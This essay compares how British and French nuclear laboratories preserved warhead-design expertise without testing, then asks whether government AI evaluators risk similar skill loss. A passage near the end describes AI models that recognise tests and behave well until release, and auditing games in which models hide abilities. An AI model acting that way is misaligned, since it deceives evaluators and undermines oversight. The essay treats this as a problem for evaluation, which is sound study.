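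The House of Commons Defence Committee accepted ministers' assurances that they had not already decided to replace Trident. But it thought some of the spending, including a new laser called Orion, could have waited for that decision, on the principle that large investments should follow policy decisions. That is good practice for buildings but hard to apply to designers, who take about ten years to train. If AWE had waited for the 2020 announcement before recruiting any designers, it would not have had a fully trained new one until about 2030.

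Greenpeace had a different objection. It wanted AWE to maintain the warhead by engineering, and argued that studying the physics ever more closely would create doubts and then political pressure to test again. This resembles Ray Kidder's case for keeping tested designs unchanged, and has the same weakness, that someone must still decide which small changes matter. The problem is worse in Britain because there is no second national laboratory to consult.

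Bennett's word "indistinguishable" was probably too strong. The same lasers and computers serve both purposes, but American experience suggests that maintenance exercises only part of a designer's skill. AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), which covers the year to March 2025, describes the "reconstitution of capabilities" that had been missing for a considerable time. It also reports several critical trials, some of a kind AWE had not attempted for more than ten years. This suggests that looking after the Trident warhead had not kept every skill in use, but the report does not name the lost capabilities, and they may have been in manufacturing or large-scale testing of parts rather than in design.

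AWE's physicists could check their predictions about experiments against the results, but they could not do the same for a whole warhead. In 2002 they were using a laser called HELEN to study materials at high temperature and pressure, and paired X-ray machines to photograph explosively shocked materials from two directions. The Orion laser, which replaced HELEN in the 2010s, can reach more extreme conditions.

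### How far Britain depends on the United States

A 1958 agreement lets Britain and the United States exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, and lets the United States supply Britain with non-nuclear parts. This exchange has been AWE's closest substitute for a rival laboratory. O'Nions and colleagues wrote that Britain had managed with so few tests partly because the exchange gave it access to American experience and a much larger collection of test results. They also thought it useful that the Americans worked somewhat differently, because this let each side review the other's methods independently.

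The exchange involves people as well as documents, so it can also pass on tacit knowledge. By 2002 British scientists were running experiments with the American laboratories, some of them in the tunnels in Nevada.

Britain also depends on American hardware and therefore on American timing. Höller (2026), in *UK ratchets up nuclear spending*, reports that Britain cannot keep refurbishing its old warhead once the Americans move to the W93, because its warheads must stay certified for flight in the re-entry body, or outer shell, that it shares with the US Navy. The new British warhead, Astraea, will use the same re-entry body as the W93, the Mk7. AWE's designers therefore got to work on their first new warhead in a generation largely because the Americans were developing one.

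The Independent noted that Britain has to build its own warheads to avoid breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whatever it exchanges with the United States. AWE must therefore employ people who can make a warhead and judge whether it will work. The government calls the warheads "sovereign", while many outside analysts suspect that the Trident warhead closely follows the American W76. Nobody can determine how much of the nuclear design is AWE's own without access to both designs, which are secret.

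If the exchange ended, AWE would still have its staff, its codes and the data it already holds. It could probably maintain the existing warhead for some years. Designing a new one would be much harder, because AWE would lose its only reviewers with comparable knowledge, and possibly the re-entry body too. Even if the exchange continues, American reviewers with test experience are retiring at the same time as British ones. The two countries' laboratories have also shared data for more than sixty years, so they may make the same mistakes, as Los Alamos and Livermore did about ageing in the 1960s.

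### Hiring for Astraea

Astraea will be the first British warhead that AWE develops without underground tests, according to a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy paper quoted in The War Zone's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead*. The ministry is relying on AWE's long technical experience and its investment in simulation, materials science and laser physics.

AWE grew by 19% in the year to March 2025, measured in full-time posts and including agency staff and secondees.

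| Type of work | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1,298 | 1,394 | +7% |
| Engineering and manufacturing | 3,314 | 4,088 | +23% |
| Business services | 3,139 | 3,756 | +20% |
| Total | 7,751 | 9,238 | +19% |

Scientists were the smallest group and grew most slowly. That may be reasonable for an organisation preparing to build a warhead, and new designers are only useful if there are enough experienced ones to teach them. But total staff numbers are a poor measure of design skill, since only 15% of the staff were scientists and designers are a small part of that group.

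AWE reports that just over 6% of staff left during the year, within its limit of 8%. To grow so fast despite these departures, it must have hired about 2,000 people, so more than a fifth of the workforce had been there for less than a year. It still had about 12% fewer staff than it had forecast it would need. AWE argues that its forecasts were too high, because it completed 94% of its planned milestones. That may be right, although a shortage of experienced staff to teach recruits would take years to affect milestones.

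AWE was also sponsoring about 100 doctorates and had hired around 500 graduates, apprentices and students on placement. These newcomers need equipment to learn on, but AWE's ten most sensitive pieces of major equipment were available only 62% of the time, against a target of 85%. The nuclear safety regulator kept Aldermaston under closer than normal supervision from 2013 until March 2025 because its facilities were ageing and their replacements were late.

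More than half of Aldermaston's 1,200 or so buildings date from before 1960. *Plans for 10-year nuclear weapons factory rebuild* (Hinman, 2026) reports that AWE will apply this winter for permission to replace some of them over ten years, and expects to add more than 1,500 jobs later. The work would then finish in the late 2030s, when outside analysts expect the Astraea warhead to start entering service. AWE may have to bring new staff, buildings and a new warhead into use together, which would make the cause of any failure as hard to find as it was with Fogbank.

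The warhead is at an early stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* describes it as a concept with a "very close connection" to the W93. The government has not published a total cost, and figures for early spending differ. The Federation gives £127 million by March 2022, while *Extreme Circumstances*, a 2022 report from the British research group Nuclear Information Service, gives £214 million by March 2021. The two figures may cover different things.

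Parliament has had similar trouble. In June 2026 the Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that the ministry was not open enough about its nuclear spending, which had reached £10.9 billion a year, or 18% of the defence budget, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. The government has since agreed to seek a new Commons committee to examine the nuclear programmes, whose members the prime minister would appoint (UK government, *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise*). The committee could ask how many of AWE's designers have ever tested a weapon, which AWE does not publish, but it could not judge how good the designers are.

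### The final French tests

French designers had more warning than the British. *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), a history by France's atomic energy commission (CEA), explains that the commission's military applications division, CEA-DAM, began preparing in 1991 for a sharp reduction in testing. The 1992 moratorium still took the division by surprise and forced it to rework its plans. In 1994 President Mitterrand told the defence establishment to develop the weapons of 2010 without any new tests.

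CEA-DAM's main idea was the "robust" charge, a nuclear design whose performance depends little on small manufacturing differences or on physics that the codes of the time represented poorly. Certifying such a design takes less judgment. French designers had previously used repeated tests to refine their weapons instead. Their last warhead of that kind, the TN 75, had exceptional technical characteristics and relied on a considerable number of tests, according to a 2014 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

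Roger Baleras, the director of CEA-DAM, wanted to try out the robust charge in real explosions before testing ended for good. He had worked there since it opened in 1958 and had been involved in French testing from the start. President Chirac allowed a final series in 1995 and 1996, and CEA-DAM used it to test the robust principle and run physics experiments with many more instruments than usual.

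The handover was therefore planned, but the plan depended on the newly elected Chirac ending Mitterrand's testing moratorium. Had he kept it, CEA-DAM would have had to build its next warheads around an idea it had never tested. The Americans later faced the same difficulty with the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

### Warheads without a test of the final design

The Simulation programme, which France launched as testing ended, combines better physics, more powerful computers and laboratory experiments. It had to guarantee two new warheads, the TNA for aircraft missiles and the TNO for submarine missiles, neither of which had undergone a nuclear test in its final form. The tests of 1995 and 1996 had validated the robust concept, and simulation had to cover the differences between the test devices and the finished weapons, according to a note published by Sauvons le climat, a French association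 that supports nuclear power. CEA-DAM had delivered all the TNO warheads by mid-2018, its director later told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale.

CEA-DAM puts its accumulated physics into a "guarantee standard", a chain of programs with the data they need and instructions for using them. It produced three versions between 1996 and 2016, each more precise than the last. The instructions specify which model to apply and when, in an attempt to write down some of what American designers called judgment. CEA-DAM has also been calculating formulas from basic physics to replace those that earlier scientists had adjusted to fit experiments. A newcomer using the new formulas has less need to know why a retired colleague chose a particular number.

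The first computer built for the programme, in 2001, could perform 5 trillion operations a second. Its current successor, EXA1, can perform more than 100,000 trillion, according to display panels from CEA (2026). CEA-DAM developed several of the programme's computers with the French company Bull, partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

The programme's most famous machine is the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux, the French counterpart of Livermore's National Ignition Facility. CEA-DAM designed it to focus 176 beams on a target a few millimetres across. Its first experiments took place in October 2014, too late to contribute to the TNA warhead, which entered service in 2009, and late in the development of the TNO. Both warheads relied on a smaller four-beam prototype and on an X-ray machine called AIRIX, which ran from 1999 to 2012.

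None of the experiments covers the whole operation of a weapon. CEA-DAM says that it validates its codes "by part" and that old nuclear tests, which it calls irreplaceable, are the only data against which it can check everything at once. The history is subtitled "story of a success", and CEA-DAM did meet its obligation to replace both warheads. It has good grounds to believe that the new warheads would perform as predicted, but it has not observed them doing so.

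### How CEA-DAM judges new designers

CEA-DAM's history describes training and certifying experts as the main difficulty for a country that can no longer conduct nuclear tests, because confidence in the deterrent ultimately rests on those experts. France used to train and certify designers through nuclear tests, and a designer had to succeed in several before he could take responsibility for guaranteeing a weapon.

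CEA-DAM says it has a replacement for tests in this role, whereas the Los Alamos designer whom McNamara called Robert complained that nothing had replaced them. Experienced engineers teach "apprentices" to use the models with good judgment, which CEA-DAM considers much harder than getting a result from a computer. The apprentices then work on laboratory experiments that each resemble one phase of a weapon's operation. CEA-DAM uses the Laser Mégajoule and EPURE, an X-ray facility in Burgundy, first to train the apprentices and then to qualify them.

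A CEA job advertisement for a designer describes much the same work. The recruit needs general training in physics and will compare simulations with old test data and new experiments, propose experiments that could distinguish between rival models, and work with experienced designers. Proposing such experiments is good training because designers have to accept that a model they favour might be wrong and work out how to test it.

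CEA-DAM has not published how many experiments an apprentice must predict, how accurately, who decides whether they pass or how many fail. The method also has the same gap as the codes, because it tests designers on each phase separately. If an apprentice predicts each of three phases correctly 90% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all three predictions will be right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Someone who understands each phase may also misjudge how one affects the next, which only a nuclear test could show directly.

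The new facilities also opened late in the careers of designers who had worked during the testing era. A French designer who was 38 at the last test in January 1996 would have been about 56 when the Laser Mégajoule and EPURE opened in 2014. She might have had five or ten years left to teach apprentices on the machines that CEA-DAM now uses to qualify them. CEA-DAM's timeline runs from the "old designers" of the last test to the "new designers" who guarantee weapons by simulation, but it does not show how many of the old designers stayed, or for how long.

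### EPURE, the shared laboratory

In 2002 AWE was planning a new facility for hydrodynamic experiments. France needed one too, and the two governments found their requirements and timetables similar enough for one facility to serve both. On 2 November 2010 they signed a treaty to share it. The shared facility, EPURE, is at CEA-DAM's Valduc site, and a partner centre at Aldermaston develops the X-ray machines and instruments. EPURE opened in 2014 with a single X-ray beam, with two more planned by 2022 so that scientists could photograph an experiment from several angles or at several moments.

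Britain and France pay equal shares of the costs of building, running and eventually dismantling EPURE. Each country carries out its own experiments there in full sovereignty and has no right to the other's results.

The teams do share experience in taking measurements and running experiments, and CEA says the trust between them encourages scientific debate and friendly competition. This probably helps the specialists who build X-ray machines and read the images. It helps designers much less, because their most important judgments concern the results they are not allowed to discuss. British designers would find it especially hard to share their work with French colleagues, because much of it may draw on American secrets.

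The two governments could cooperate more closely. In 2021 a member of the Assemblée nationale asked CEA-DAM's director whether Britain might also work with France on the Laser Mégajoule. In the Northwood Declaration of 2025 the two countries promised more nuclear cooperation, including on research, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. They also said their forces remain independent, so neither is likely to let the other review its warheads soon.

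### The two approaches compared

It is hard to tell which country spent less on keeping its expertise. CEA-DAM puts the public investment in Simulation at about €7 billion over 20 years, or €350 million a year. Britain plans to spend £15 billion on its warhead programme during the current Parliament, at least £3 billion a year, but that also covers new factories, the existing warheads and Astraea. The French also say simulation made guaranteeing their weapons 60% cheaper than it had been with tests. That estimate was repeated at a 2018 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, but it dates from 2000, before CEA-DAM had built most of the machines, so it was largely a forecast.

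Staff numbers are also hard to compare. CEA-DAM had about 5,100 people, three-quarters of them working on weapons and the Simulation programme, when its director spoke to the Assemblée nationale in the 2022–23 session. That total is less than half of AWE's present workforce, but CEA-DAM buys a great deal from French industry, and AWE is in the middle of a rebuilding programme.

France is more independent of the United States than Britain is. It has its own missiles, test data and computers, and it chose when to replace its warheads. It has still worked with the Americans on optical parts for the big lasers and used a particle accelerator at Los Alamos for basic physics. Because of this independence, CEA-DAM had to pay for a full set of machines and could not consult the data from a thousand American tests.

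Britain has a better outside check on its designers than France does, because American reviewers know the subject, have their own codes and can see classified work. Britain's civil safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has no authority over warhead design, which it leaves to a regulator inside the defence ministry. In France, the technical credibility of simulation now rests entirely on the director of CEA-DAM, according to research published by IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute. University scientists can use about a quarter of the time on the Laser Mégajoule and may well catch errors in the general physics, but they do not review warheads.

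France did better than Britain at keeping designers at work on new warheads, which may matter most for preserving tacit knowledge. People who had tested weapons could work with their successors on the TNA and then the TNO, and help make decisions about a real weapon. Most of the AWE staff who designed the Trident warhead had probably retired before Britain ordered another. RUSI's *The UK's New Nuclear Warhead* notes that the British are now starting again, with American help, on a task they have not attempted for 30 years and have never completed without a nuclear test.

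The French advantage may not last. CEA-DAM is already preparing the warheads that will follow the TNA and TNO, according to GAENA's *Simulation et dissuasion nucléaire* (2024), a paper by retired staff of the atomic energy commission. A designer who was 38 at the last French test is now about 68, so these warheads will be the first that CEA-DAM designs almost entirely without designers who worked during the testing era.

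## Whether government AI evaluators face the same loss

Governments have begun to rely on AI evaluators, whose judgment, like that of nuclear weapons scientists, outsiders can hardly check. Evaluators test what an AI model can do and how it behaves, if possible before the developer releases it. The main public bodies doing this are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

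Neither has an ageing workforce. Both were founded in 2023, so even their founding staff have had only about three years in the job, less than a third of the time it took to train a weapons designer. If they lose skills, it will probably be because people leave for better jobs, a government cuts the budget, or developers stop giving the evaluators access. The comparison with weapons laboratories is an inference from the similarity of the work, not from a known case of a government evaluator losing a skill.

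### Staff and money

Congress gives the American centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American figure, which it counts as $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at the American centre at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computing.

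IFP and Transformer describe a wide range of proposals for the centre's funding:

| Funding for the American centre | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regular funding, 2026 | $10m |
| Funding including the loan, 2026 | about $15m |
| Most that a current House bill can authorise | $20m |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre | $26m |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27m |
| IFP's estimate for all the work the administration has assigned | $84m |
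| Draft Great American AI Act | $100m |

The House Science Committee advanced the $20 million bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would also establish the centre in law, making it harder for an administration to abolish.

In October 2026 the British government promised its institute an extra £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of the institute's budget, by the ratios above.

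### Cuts and reorganisations

FAI's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that newly hired American civil servants are much easier to fire during their probation period. In February 2025 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, faced cuts at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One campaigner told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would "severely impact the government's capacity" to study AI safety. Most of the institute's staff were on probation, but Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that it had so far escaped the cuts, partly because members of Congress and the technology industry supported it.

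Firing the newest employees would have removed most of the institute, including many of its best people. At a weapons laboratory, the same rule would have spared every designer with test experience. NNSA's federal workforce fared worse than the AI evaluators. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the agency has lost more staff than it had gained through recent hiring.

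The centre has had more trouble keeping directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By November the head of NIST was acting director, other staff had left, and officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would bring them closer to decision-makers, but in such a small organisation they may be a large share of the people able to teach newcomers.

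Britain reorganised too when the new Burnham government disbanded the institute's parent department in July 2026. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". In September Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The promise of £120 million came a month later, so the institute does not seem to have lost political support in the upheaval.

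### How much of the skill is tacit

Besides scoring a model's answers, evaluators have to find the conditions in which it performs best. A model usually works inside other software, called scaffolding, which may let it use tools, keep notes or try again after a mistake. IFP says that performance increasingly depends on this scaffolding, so evaluators have to experiment with it. They also have to read what the model wrote while working out its answer, which can run to hundreds of pages, because a correct answer may have come from trying every possibility and a wrong one from a badly written question.

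A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators lack the skill to draw it out. The Glasgow group's early measurements of sapphire were ambiguous in the same way.

In a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute asks for "good research taste", meaning an ability to identify what matters, choose productive directions and avoid dead ends. This sounds much like what weapons designers called judgment, but employers can also value skills that could be written down. IFP talked to members of leading evaluation organisations, but to estimate costs, and it was arguing for a larger budget. This evidence is much thinner than MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews.

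Evaluators can pass on some of their work far more easily than the laser builders could. An evaluator can give a colleague the scaffolding itself, with every setting included, even if no one knows which settings matter. The colleague may still struggle when the next model needs different scaffolding, because knowing what to change is probably the more tacit part of the job.

An institute could measure how much it depends on its experienced staff. It could give two groups of newcomers the same model and the same files, let only one group consult the experts, and compare how much ability each group drew out of the model. If it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, it could repeat the test on the same model years later.

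### Practice depends on access

No treaty stops evaluators from testing real AI models, but they need developers' cooperation to test them before release. The British institute offers its recruits early access to several leading models. The American centre signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements, without explanation.

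A British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models, an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Transformer found support for this in the developers' own documents. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. This does not show that the Americans are less skilled, because developers choose what to include and because the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June, although its staff kept testing.

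The ban on publishing could do slower damage. The British institute advertises the chance to publish as a benefit of the job, and researchers who want colleagues to see their work may avoid an employer that keeps it private. Outside experts also cannot point out mistakes in an assessment they have not seen.

Evaluators learn about some of their mistakes after a model's release. If they judge that a model cannot do something and users then get it to do so, the error may become public within months. Weapons designers lost that kind of correction when nuclear testing stopped. But if a developer holds back a model because of an evaluator's warning, it may never become clear whether the warning was justified.

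Models can also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test might behave well until after its release, and evaluators would then draw the wrong conclusions even if they practised daily. The British institute studies this problem partly through auditing games, in which one team typically prepares models that may be hiding an ability and another team tries to work out which ones are. The games can prove the second team wrong, as nuclear tests in Nevada once could prove weapons designers wrong. It is less clear how far success in the games carries over to real models, because an ability that people hide deliberately may look different from one that a model hides without anybody intending it.

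### Hiring the skill back

Weapons laboratories cannot hire trained designers from private industry, but government AI evaluators can recruit from AI companies and nonprofits, which employ people with many of the necessary skills. The British institute's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. Most posts at the British institute require only a basic security check, so recruits can probably start sooner than new staff at a weapons laboratory.

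Pay is a bigger obstacle. Most British offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and about half of that is a technical allowance on top of the base salary. Someone on £90,000 has a base salary of £44,195, and the institute calculates its pension contribution on the base alone. IFP assumes an average salary of about $195,000 for the American centre's technical staff, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It thinks the centre would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with industry.

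Government AI evaluators take people on for both long and short periods. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* offers a permanent post at £115,000, but the institute has also offered six-month contracts to people starting out in research. The American centre takes guest researchers as well as federal employees, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. People on short stays bring recent experience from outside, but they take much of it with them when they leave.

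Politics can also prevent rehiring. Burns had the technical background and had already taken the job when he was removed, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern when former company staff test their old employer's models, but a government that excludes everyone who has worked for a leading developer loses many of the best candidates.

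Some of the skill may be hard to find outside government. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, an evaluator may need to compare its answers with secret information. IFP expects the centre to develop such tests with other agencies, including the Department of Energy. This part of the centre's work is the most like that of the weapons laboratories, and it would be hard to hire a replacement from a company for someone who had done it for years. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, and the candidates include the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the weapons laboratories.

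### Knowledge that dates within months

Warheads stay in service for decades, so a designer's notes from the 1990s may still contain the answer to a current question. Tarassenko puts a generation of AI models at about four months. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. An evaluator's finding that only a few companies' models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack may therefore be out of date within half a year.

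IFP expects the tests themselves to last longer and says they can run for "many years" before they need major updates. That may be right for questions about dangerous biology, because the underlying science changes slowly. It is less likely for tests of general ability, because a test cannot show which of the leading models is more capable once they all answer every question correctly.

An interruption in funding would therefore harm an AI evaluator sooner than a weapons laboratory, but the evaluator would probably recover much faster. A hiring freeze at a design laboratory may take ten years to reduce the number of trained designers. If an AI evaluator closed for a year, the harm would begin at once, because developers would release about three generations of models without its tests. When it reopened, most of the findings it had missed would no longer matter, and its new staff could learn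 on the latest models.

Access and working relationships might take longer to rebuild than a set of test results. An evaluator has to know which engineer at a company can explain a strange result, when a biologist's objection is serious, and what an official needs to understand before making a decision. Sims called this transactional knowledge. The British institute seems to have more of it. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Leung has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser.

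The US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 after a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. The centre appears to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its tests had little influence on the decision. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to the centre, so its staff could remain excellent evaluators and still have little effect. The weapons laboratories, whose advice is part of a formal annual assessment, have largely avoided this problem.

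The raw records of old tests may remain useful after the conclusions are outdated. If researchers discover a new sign that a model has recognised a test, they can search earlier transcripts for it and identify which past results to distrust. Records of the impurities in each batch of Fogbank's ingredients could have helped Y-12 in the same way.

### Outside evaluators and AI tools

A government that lost its own evaluators could turn to nonprofits that also test AI models, such as METR, which the British institute names as a possible research partner. Their staff work on current systems all year, so they would stay in practice better than the proposed reserve of retired weapons workers.

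A government could pay such people for advice or try to hire them. IFP's budget for the American centre includes money for outside specialists, equal to 10% of spending on staff and overheads. But a nonprofit's staff may not be free to tell a government everything a developer has shown them, and the developer could presumably withdraw their access. An outside group without security clearances also could not take over tests that depend on secret information.

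AI tools now do some of the evaluation work. The British institute expects recruits to its model transparency team to build and supervise AI agents and check the quality of the agents' work. The team develops auditing agents, which look for problems in other AI systems. An agent can read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning much faster than a person, and its software and instructions remain when an employee leaves.

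The tools could also weaken the skill they are supposed to preserve. A newcomer who reads only an agent's summary gets less practice at spotting oddities in a transcript. An agent may also miss the same things as the model it is examining, especially if one company made both. Evaluators could check for this by planting known problems in a sample of transcripts and counting how many the agents and the junior staff each find on their own. If the agents' score rose every year while the juniors' score fell, the institute would know it was losing the ability to check its own tools.
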